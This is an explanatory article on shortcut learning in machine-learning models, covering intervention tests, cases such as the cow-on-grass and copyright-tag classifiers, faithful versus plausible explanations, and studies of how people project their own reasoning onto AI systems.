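# Can we tell whether a model's predictions rest on human-like grounds?

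## What does it mean for a prediction to rest on human-like grounds?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into a prediction using a rule learned from examples. The input may be a photograph, a medical scan, a job application or a typed question, and the prediction may be a label, a number or a passage of text. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions on the examples are mostly right. The model then applies whatever rule those numbers define.

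People who depend on such predictions often know how accurate they are but seldom know what they are based on. A model can give the same answer as a radiologist or recruiter but base it on something in the input that neither would consider. This difference may never show while new inputs resemble the training examples. It matters to reviewers, meaning anyone who must judge a model before others rely on it, such as auditors, regulators, clinicians or developers.

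A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can respond to, from a pattern of pixels to a concept such as "has wheels". The *grounds* of a prediction are the features it causally depends on and the way the model combines them. Grounds are *human-like* if a competent person would also use them for the same judgement. How a model combines features matters as much as which features it uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard image networks of the time labelled an elephant. People use texture too, but in this case they give more weight to the cat's outline.

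### Changing one thing at a time

Cows and grass often appear together in photographs, so an accurate cow detector's answers will correlate with grass whether or not the detector uses it. To find out whether it does, a reviewer needs an *intervention*, which means changing one feature, holding the rest of the input fixed, and running the model again. A prediction depends on a feature if changing that feature alone would change the prediction.

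Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give this test a precise form for image classifiers. A classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Let z(x) be the score of the winning label on image x, and z(x′) the score of that same label on a matched copy from which the experimenter has removed one visual cue. The effect of the cue is

Δ = z(x) − z(x′).

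If Δ is positive, the model used the cue as evidence for the label, even if removing the cue doesn't change the label. Suppose a classifier gives two points for a cow's shape and one for grass, and answers "cow" at 1.5 points or more. A cow on grass scores 3 and the same cow on sand scores 2, so the answer is "cow" both times, although a third of the original score came from the grass. If a fence hides half the cow and its shape earns only one point, removing the grass lowers the score from 2 to 1 and changes the answer. "Prediction" in the test therefore has to include the model's scores when a reviewer can get them.

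Changing one feature at a time can also fail to reveal that a model depends on a feature. For example, a rule might answer "cow" if an image contains either a cow shape or grass. If the image shows a cow in a meadow, removing either the grass or the cow shape doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. Testing the rule on an empty meadow would show that it uses grass, because it would still answer "cow". So a reviewer has to vary features in combination, and over many inputs, before concluding that a model ignores one of them.

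### The cow and the grass

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) is the source of the usual illustration of the problem, a cow on a beach. It shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service, produced for three photographs of cows. The service labeled the pasture scene "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. For a third picture, also by the water, the most specific animal label was "mammal". Three photographs and one service are too few to measure the problem, so an invented example with numbers is useful.

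A hypothetical test set has 1,000 images, 500 of cows and 500 of other subjects. Grass appears under 95% of the cows and 5% of the other subjects. One classifier's only rule is to answer "cow" whenever there is grass. A second identifies cows by shape and gets a random 5% of images wrong.

| Images | Number | Grass classifier correct | Shape classifier correct (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 451 |
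| Cows elsewhere | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Other subjects on grass | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Other subjects elsewhere | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

The grass classifier and the shape classifier both score 95% on the full set of 1,000 images. On the 50 images where the presence of grass doesn't match the label, the grass classifier scores 0% and the shape classifier about 95%. A reviewer who draws 20 images at random from the full set will find, on average, one of those 50.

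If the reviewer now swaps the backgrounds, putting every subject that stood on grass onto sand and every other subject onto grass, the grass classifier changes its answer on all 1,000 images. Its accuracy drops to 5%, because it now gets right only the 50 images it used to get wrong. The shape classifier gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy stays at 95%. This assumes that it misclassifies the same animals every time. If its errors instead occurred at random and independently on each run, about 95 answers would change between two runs on identical images, and the reviewer would have to measure that noise first. Another advantage of counting changed answers is that the reviewer doesn't need to know the correct ones.

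Grass is a *shortcut* here, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task was meant to test. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the whole decision rule, not just the feature. They trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three would also work on new images of the same kind, so testing on such images cannot show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters broke the link between position and category, the network fell to random guessing, so it had learned position. The people who set the task meant the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images indicated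 that.

In real photographs, a pasted animal leaves odd edges and lighting, and these may cause a model's errors instead of the missing grass. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with two sets of images in which the object was pasted onto a new background. In one set the background came from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the marks of editing, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects what the background conveys about the class. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 13 to 22 for classifiers trained only on the part of it that covers the nine broad test classes. Both groups included ResNet-50, a common image network of the period. These networks evidently relied partly on the object and partly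 on its surroundings, which places them between the two imaginary classifiers.

Researchers have since applied the method to vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests these models on synthetic images with and without a suspect feature, and treats a marked loss of accuracy when the feature is present as a sign that the model relies on it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which covers 18 variants of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, argues against inferring reliance on the background from accuracy alone, because a model may fail on an unusual scene by confusing two similar classes. It instead varies one visual factor at a time. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) justifies its method by warning that newer models may still follow the background even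 when evidence of the object is absent or contradicts it.

### Human-like, legitimate and reliable

Human-like grounds need not be legitimate or reliable. Grounds are *legitimate* if the purpose and rules of the task allow a decision to rest on them, and *reliable* if predictions based on them stay accurate in new conditions. The three properties are easy to confuse because some grounds have all of them. A cow's shape, for example, is a feature that people use to recognize cows, that the task permits, and that still works when the cow is on a beach.

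Human-like grounds are not always legitimate. An argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is agreeable, yet people accept arguments more readily when they agree with the conclusion. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2024 that found the same bias in large language models. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes, a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. A "competent" recruiter is better understood as one who can do the task to the ordinary standard of people who do it. If the word also required ignoring gender, it would build in legitimacy, and we could no longer ask separately whether grounds are human-like and whether they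 are legitimate.

Legitimate grounds can be unreliable. Beery and colleagues also studied camera traps, automatic wildlife cameras fixed in one place, with a classifier called Inception-v3. On full images, its error rate was 19% at locations it had met in training and 41% at new ones, which suggests that it relied on the background. Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal, a proper basis for naming a species, reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The box still includes a little background, and lighting and viewing angle also change with the location. Grounds can also be reliable but illegitimate. If ethnicity predicted loan defaults in every city a lender entered, it would be a reliable basis for lending decisions but still an indefensible one. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* uses credit scoring to argue that good performance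 never shows that a task was worth setting.

A method can be reliable without being human-like. Many computers add numbers correctly by converting them to binary and converting the total back, which hardly anyone does. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, so giving grass some weight when identifying a cow is human-like, but it doesn't help when the cow is on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that missing context affects people's judgements much less than the networks', so the comparison should include how much weight each gives to context. They also note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, so whether human-likeness is the right standard remains open.

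### The level at which the claim applies

A silicon machine obviously differs from a person, so a claim of human-likeness needs to specify which differences matter. The usual framework comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information, and used a cash register to explain them.

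The top level is *what* the device computes, and why. A cash register adds because addition meets shoppers' expectations that the order of the goods won't change the bill and that returning an item will cancel its price. The middle level is the *procedure*, which consists of a way to represent the input and output and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. The register might represent prices in Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the *hardware*, such as metal wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with different hardware.

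A prediction rests on human-like grounds if the model reaches it by a procedure like the one people use. Matching answers are evidence about what the model computes, and Geirhos and colleagues call the step from matching answers to a matching procedure the "same strategy assumption". Differences in hardware don't make the grounds less human-like, because the same procedure can run on different hardware.

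We can learn about a procedure from outside by observing how it fails, because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or denied information they need. Largely on evidence from human perception, he and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from two eyes, though they kept their account of what the brain computes. The 50 awkward cow pictures are a similar test. Ku and colleagues cite another example from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29. Someone counting the letters one by one would have no reason to find 29 so much harder, and Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to 30 being more common in ordinary text.

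Changing a model's inputs can show which features a prediction depends on and how they jointly affect it, but it may not reveal the intermediate steps. For example, a binary adder and a decimal adder give the same total for every pair of whole numbers within their range, so changing those numbers can't distinguish them. Evidence about the intermediate steps has to come from failures at the edges of a system's range or from examining its internals.

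### Faithful and plausible explanations

Instead of running interventions, a reviewer might ask for an explanation, such as a highlighted image, a list of important words, or a paragraph of reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. In the terms used here, a faithful explanation correctly identifies what the prediction depended on.

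Suppose the grass classifier comes with a text generator that explains each answer. If it explained the answer "cow" with "four legs, horns and a broad muzzle", the explanation would be plausible but false. "Green texture in the lower half of the image" would strike most readers as a poor reason, but it would be true, and a reviewer could learn from it not to use the classifier on beach photos. A generator whose explanations always sounded sensible would hide such problems from the reviewer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation has legal consequences.

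They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Raters who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation, and raters who don't understand it can only judge how convincing the explanation is. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the model used. They also don't exempt models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, because that label is itself a claim that needs checking.

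We can test an explanation by erasing words from the input. Erasing the words the explanation identifies as decisive should change the prediction, and erasing the words it ranks lowest should not. An explanation that simplifies a model must differ from it somewhere, so few explanations will pass on every input. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They want researchers to establish the models, tasks and kinds of input for which an explanation is faithful enough to use. An explanation method might pass on film reviews and fail on question answering, so a reviewer needs results for the model and kind of input under review.

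## Why do people assume that machines reason as they do?

People predict one another largely by imagining what they would do themselves. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) cites evidence that people who know nothing specific about someone's preferences or beliefs start by assuming that person is similar to them. This usually works, because people have similar senses and learn similar things. If a colleague looks at a photograph and says "cow", she has almost certainly recognised the animal rather than guessed it from the grass.

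Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers extend this habit to animals and machines when they make the "same strategy assumption", inferring from matching answers that the procedure matches too. Their example is rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls. Rats see colour poorly, so the result was puzzling until the experimenters discovered that the rats were telling the paints apart by smell. Once they controlled for smell, the ability vanished. Geirhos and colleagues had the story from a personal communication, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. The experimenters knew that a rat's brain differs from a person's, but still assumed that rats would distinguish colours by sight. Someone who knows that a neural network is only arithmetic can likewise assume that it recognises objects by shape.

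Good performance is weaker evidence of a classifier's method than it seems. A test score favors one explanation of the method over another only if the score is more likely under that explanation, and the two invented classifiers, one using grass and the other shape, scored the same on ordinary images. We rarely notice this problem with a colleague because we have ruled out the grass rule before she answers. We infer her method mostly from what we already know about people, and that knowledge doesn't apply to a trained network.

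Psychologists who compare species have a rule against this mistake. In 1894 Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it equally well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution in machine learning, where a result that a shortcut would account for is no reason to credit the model with a high-level ability. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the higher ability, but it doesn't settle which explanation is true. Applying it without further tests could lead to the opposite bias, denying competence to any system that works differently from humans.

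### Psychological accounts

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the best-known general theory, which names three factors that lead people to treat nonhuman things as human. The first is that people know more about people than about any other kind of agent, so they draw on that knowledge most readily. The second is the wish to understand and predict the things they deal with. The third is the wish for company, which leads lonely people to find it in pets and gadgets. Loneliness is unlikely to matter much in an audit, but the other two factors apply to a reviewer who must approve an opaque model, because the reviewer needs to predict its behaviour and has little to go on except knowledge of people.

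People may assume that a machine reasons as they do even when they know it isn't human. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to computers while denying that computers call for them. For example, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if out of politeness. But these experiments concern manners, and a person can be polite to a computer without holding any view about how it reaches its answers.

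The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers it useful to treat a machine as a thinker. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a thing's behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want, and then what a rational agent with those beliefs and wants would do. The standard example is a chess computer, whose opponent can often predict its next move by looking for the best move on the board, without knowing anything about its program. This works even though the program may examine far more positions than any human player could. So predicting a machine's answers this way, even successfully, is no evidence that it reaches them as a person would.

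In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) uses the term "cognitive anthropomorphism" for the expectation that artificial intelligence will have the same nature as human intelligence. He uses it to explain why the errors of image classifiers strike users as strange. People can have this expectation without believing that the machine has feelings. A reviewer may think of a cow classifier as a lifeless tool and still expect it to recognise cows by their horns and legs.

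That person could be projecting any of three things onto the classifier. Projecting *answers* means expecting it to say "cow" wherever the person would. Projecting *difficulty* means expecting it to succeed on the pictures that people find easy and fail on those they find hard, such as a cow in thick fog. Projecting *grounds* means expecting it to use the features that a person would use. A classifier can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others. The grass classifier gives the answer people expect on 95% of ordinary images, but it doesn't use the features they expect on any of them. Experimenters have mostly studied answers and difficulty, which are much easier to score.

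### Predicting a machine's answers

Yang and colleagues asked people to predict ResNet-50's answers on 89 photographs. For each photograph, participants chose between the correct label and one other. The other label was the network's actual answer if it had been wrong, or a class it often confused with the correct one if it had been right. The 41 people who were given no explanation of the network's behaviour predicted that it would give the correct label in 73% of trials, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs, or 34%.

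Yang and colleagues interpret the 73% as projection. People find these photographs easy, so if they expect the network to agree with them, they will expect it to be right. But the same figure could come from a belief that image classifiers are accurate, even if people don't consider how they would answer themselves. In one table, the researchers word their hypothesis as an expectation that the AI will mostly be correct. That belief would have been reasonable, because ResNet-50 was much more accurate on everyday photographs than on the study's images. The researchers had chosen many images that it got wrong, some of them from a collection designed to defeat such networks. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs questions on which a person's own answer differs from the correct one.

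He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave participants economic choices with no single correct answer, for instance between a higher payoff and an earlier one, or between a safe reward and a risky one that pays more on average. Participants first chose for themselves, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction came close to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In every problem the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also varied with the participant's own choice in the same problem.

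He and colleagues describe both patterns with one formula. Let *a* be a participant's own choice, *m* the average human choice, and *b* the amount by which GPT-4o's choice differs from that average. The participant then predicts

ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m + r·b.

Here ρ is the degree of self-projection, and r is the share of the machine's departure from the human average that people foresee. A participant with correct beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people on average invest 50 out of 100, that GPT-4o invests 80, and that ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3. Someone who would invest 70 predicts 28 + 30 + 9 = 67, and someone who would invest 30 predicts 12 + 30 + 9 = 51. Both predictions are far below 80, and they differ by 16 for the same model only because the two people would invest different amounts themselves.

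A general belief that AI is accurate can't easily explain that disagreement. It could only do so if each participant thought their own choice was right for everyone, which would still be a form of projection. The study is therefore better evidence than the 73% figure that people project their answers onto machines. He and colleagues found no evidence that experience with generative AI made predictions more accurate or substantially changed self-projection. When they repeated the experiment but asked participants to predict other people's choices, participants projected their own choices to a similar degree but were considerably more accurate. People seem to predict machines and other people in the same way, which works better for other people. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and their choices may be closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is likely to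 persist anyway, because people with different preferences would still make different predictions about the same model.

### Predicting where a machine will fail

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect a machine to struggle with the same problems that people do. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and defined each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so human difficulty barely helped predict which problems it would solve.

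People seem to predict a machine's performance partly from how hard a problem is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to solve ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, paying them more for accurate estimates. Their average estimate of 80% was nearly right, but they misjudged how ChatGPT's success varied across problems. They gave it about a 90% chance on the problems easiest for humans and about 65% on the hardest. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. A separate group of 222 people predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

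The gentler slope for ChatGPT might suggest that people only half believed that it shared their difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux express this possibility as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = w × difficulty for people + (1 − w) × difficulty for the machine.

If 80% of people miss a problem, ChatGPT fails on it 18% of the time and w is one half, the perceived difficulty is 49. But estimates for ChatGPT could also fall more slowly with difficulty than estimates for other people simply because people think machines are better at maths. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their estimates for other people fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT, which suggests that a belief in the machine's greater ability explains at least part of the difference.

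The participants may have been reasonable. They had no data on ChatGPT's performance, and human difficulty is a sensible first guess for a system trained on human writing. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection can come from limited information and need not be a simple bias. What people do after seeing some results therefore matters more. In a further part of the experiment, participants learned whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their estimate for another. Among people, solving a hard problem is a better sign of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is a worse sign than failing a hard one. Participants applied the same logic to ChatGPT. By the paper's estimates, success on a problem with a difficulty of 80 raised their expectations by about 11 points more than success on one with a difficulty of 10, and failure on the easier problem lowered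 them by about 5 points more than failure on the harder one.

People who firmly believe that machines reason as they do will never divide work sensibly with a machine whose strengths differ from theirs. When they see it beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it must also beat them at easy ones, so they give it both. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 60 practice decisions. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, each participant chose who would solve ten problems of each kind. Giving the AI only the hard ones yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it all 20.

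Half the participants practised with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used a "black box" described in impersonal language. In the main sample of 117 people, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group also chose the best division of labour more often (73% against 55%). In an earlier, larger sample, the black box also reduced over-adoption but did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging how hard the problems were for people. They told the main sample which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general, so some of the reduction in over-adoption could reflect lower trust instead of less projection.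 The difference between the groups remained after controlling for participants' initial beliefs, but a design that changed projection without changing trust would be more convincing.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and current models may fail on few of these 414 problems. The participants' reasoning could still mislead them wherever the problems a model fails on aren't the ones people find hard. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another across a much wider range of material, using questions from 79 tasks that include law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected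 18,972 such pairs of estimates.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The exceptions followed a pattern, and BERT, an older and smaller language model, learned to predict them from the text of the two questions. Some of the changed expectations were wrong. In one case, participants saw a correct answer to a question about who was playing in which position in a football match after several players had swapped places, and they became more confident that a second, very similarly worded question would be answered correctly. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, answered the first correctly and got the second wrong. The participants may have assumed that the model had a general procedure for following swaps, since a person who can follow them in one story can normally follow them in another. This is a guess,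 because the survey recorded only whether they expected a correct answer, not why.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever success seemed more likely than failure, but worst for a user who demanded 99% confidence, where misplaced trust does the most harm. They conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence. This reversal is less certain than the survey results, because all eight scores at the strictest setting lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they depend on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

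A later experiment did not find that people penalize an AI tool more for mistakes on easy tasks than for mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

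The result is evidence against a large effect on what people are willing to pay, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe, because bids were not very sensitive to the error rate. Raising it from 10% to 50% lowered bids by only 6 cents, although a 40-point drop in the expected success rate would reduce the value of a 50-cent prize by 20 cents. Anthis and colleagues had designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply a 5-point gap in beliefs after failures, which would be worth at most 2.5 cents if it carried over to this task. In a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be significantly less useful after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). An exploratory analysis also found lower bids after easy errors among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors.

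Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with a machine whose abilities differ from theirs as long as they can see the pattern. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and this doesn't confuse people. In the diagram experiment, the errors followed a visible rule that participants could learn in ten trials. Projection may therefore matter most when a machine is new to its user or its failures have no obvious pattern.

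### Predicting a machine's grounds

Two of the research teams came closer to measuring what people believe about a machine's grounds. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food would both be useless, but only the first is a mistake we can imagine a person making. The researchers paired real conversations in which the answers were equally useless but parents had rated one as more reasonable than the other. They showed the more reasonable errors to 451 current or expectant parents and the less reasonable ones to 454.

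The unreasonable errors lowered people's estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use Dewey. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in its quality. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that people expect a machine to treat texts as similar when they would themselves. This is an assumption about grounds because it concerns which properties of a question the system responds to. But the experiment measured trust and use, and nobody asked the parents what they thought Dewey was responding to.

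Yang and colleagues wanted to explain how people interpret a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Their theory is that viewers compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves. If it looks like the map they would draw to justify "quill", for example, they become more confident that the network answered "quill". To find out what people would draw, the researchers had separate groups outline the important regions of each photograph for each of two possible labels.

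The theory combines this comparison with the viewer's initial expectation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let P(c) be the probability that the viewer gives to label *c* before seeing the map *e*. Afterwards it becomes

P(c | e) = p(e | c) · P(c) / Σ p(e | c′) · P(c′),

where the sum runs over both labels. The term p(e | c) measures how well the map fits label *c*:

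p(e | c) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − s)).

Here *s* is the similarity between the map and people's own drawings for that label, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The decay rate λ, which the researchers estimated from the data, sets how quickly the fit worsens as the map and the drawings diverge.

One of the photographs offered a choice between a toaster and a quill. Suppose a viewer initially gives "toaster" a probability of 0.8 and "quill" 0.2, and that the map has a similarity of 0.3 to people's toaster drawings and 0.8 to their quill drawings. (These numbers are illustrative.) With λ = 4, the fit is 4 × exp(−2.8) ≈ 0.243 for the toaster and 4 × exp(−0.8) ≈ 1.797 for the quill. The new probability of "quill" is

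(1.797 × 0.2) / (1.797 × 0.2 + 0.243 × 0.8) ≈ 0.65.

The viewer first thought "toaster" was four times as likely as "quill", but the map fits "quill" about seven times as well, so "quill" is now more likely.

Forty-six people predicted ResNet-50's answers using saliency maps. The maps raised the share of correct predictions from 33% to 47% on images the network had got wrong, but the share fell from 86% to 83% on images it had got right. Yang and colleagues had expected the maps to help more with errors, because a network that gives a wrong answer has often used a part of the image that people would not. A network can also use such a part and be right, in which case the map misleads people. On 33 of the 89 images, the map made participants' predictions worse.

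The theory's predictions followed people's responses closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across images. Some of that agreement comes from the starting probabilities, which the researchers took from the group that saw no maps. But adding the comparison with people's drawings reliably reduced the prediction error, which is the best evidence in any of these studies that people project their own grounds onto the machine. The evidence is still indirect, because participants were asked to enclose the regions they believed "the robot" had used only for the wrong label. For the correct label, they were asked just to enclose the object. Those drawings therefore show where the object is, and the researchers assumed that people expect the network to use that region.

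The formula does not take into account what the network actually used, so a map that resembled a person's drawing of a toaster would strengthen the belief that the network had answered "toaster", whether or not the map was faithful. Reasoning text that resembles a person's own thinking may mislead readers in a similar way.

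## What have models been found to rely on instead?

### Copyright tags, hospital marks and shared words

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, a competition in which programs identified the objects in photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that labelled horse photographs correctly. On many of the photographs, the paper's saliency maps highlighted a copyright tag instead of the horse. Erasing the tag stopped the classifier from labelling the photograph "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it label that picture "horse". The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from the website Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the entrants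 noticed the tags for many years.

Models can also rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues' summary, the model did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

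An invented example shows how well a model could score by recognizing only which hospital a scan came from. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and pneumonia appears on 300 of A's and 10 of B's. A rule gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one. If we randomly draw one patient with pneumonia and one without, the rule gives the sick patient the higher score 57% of the time and the lower score about 1% of the time, and they tie otherwise. At a third hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the rule is useless there.

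Systems meant to detect COVID-19 had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed in new hospitals. They say developers had gathered the training data in a way that was nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. If the positive scans come from one source and the negative scans from another, anything that identifies the source also identifies the diagnosis. They also warn that a good result on outside data doesn't prove that a system uses signs of disease. Two hospitals can share the same irrelevant mark, so a system that relies on it could do well at both.

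The cue can also be in the wording of a text. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first. When the second does follow, the two often share many words, so a model can score well by counting shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested this with new pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't follow from it. BERT, a leading language model of the time, did very poorly on the new pairs where the right answer was "doesn't follow". An earlier test instead lowered the overlap by appending "and true is true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer.

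### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the training answers. The usual loss for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. This loss depends only on *p*, not on the reasons for the answer, so a copyright tag that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces it as much as a horse's outline that does the same.

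For models that answer questions about images, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses by ignoring the image. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that uses only the question has a higher average loss than the best model that uses both, and the difference is

L(question only) − L(question and image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

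Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is "yes" for 90% of the training images, and that the image always determines the answer. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores them and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The loss from ignoring the image would be 1 bit if half the answers were "yes", and only 0.08 bits if 99% were. So the more predictable the answers are from the questions, the smaller the penalty in training for ignoring the image.

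Training can be slow to reach the model that uses the image, even though that model has the lower loss, because models learn easy features first and this slows the learning of the others. In a two-way classifier, each training image pushes the model towards a helpful feature with a strength proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Take 1,000 training images in which grass matches the label 95% of the time and shape always matches it. At the start, the model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so the total push towards shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Suppose it learns grass first, and gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever answer the grass suggests. The 950 ordinary images then push with a strength of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each, for a total of 47.5 + 47.5 = 95. The push towards shape has fallen by about four-fifths before the model has learned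 anything about shape. If grass matched every label, the push towards shape would shrink towards zero.

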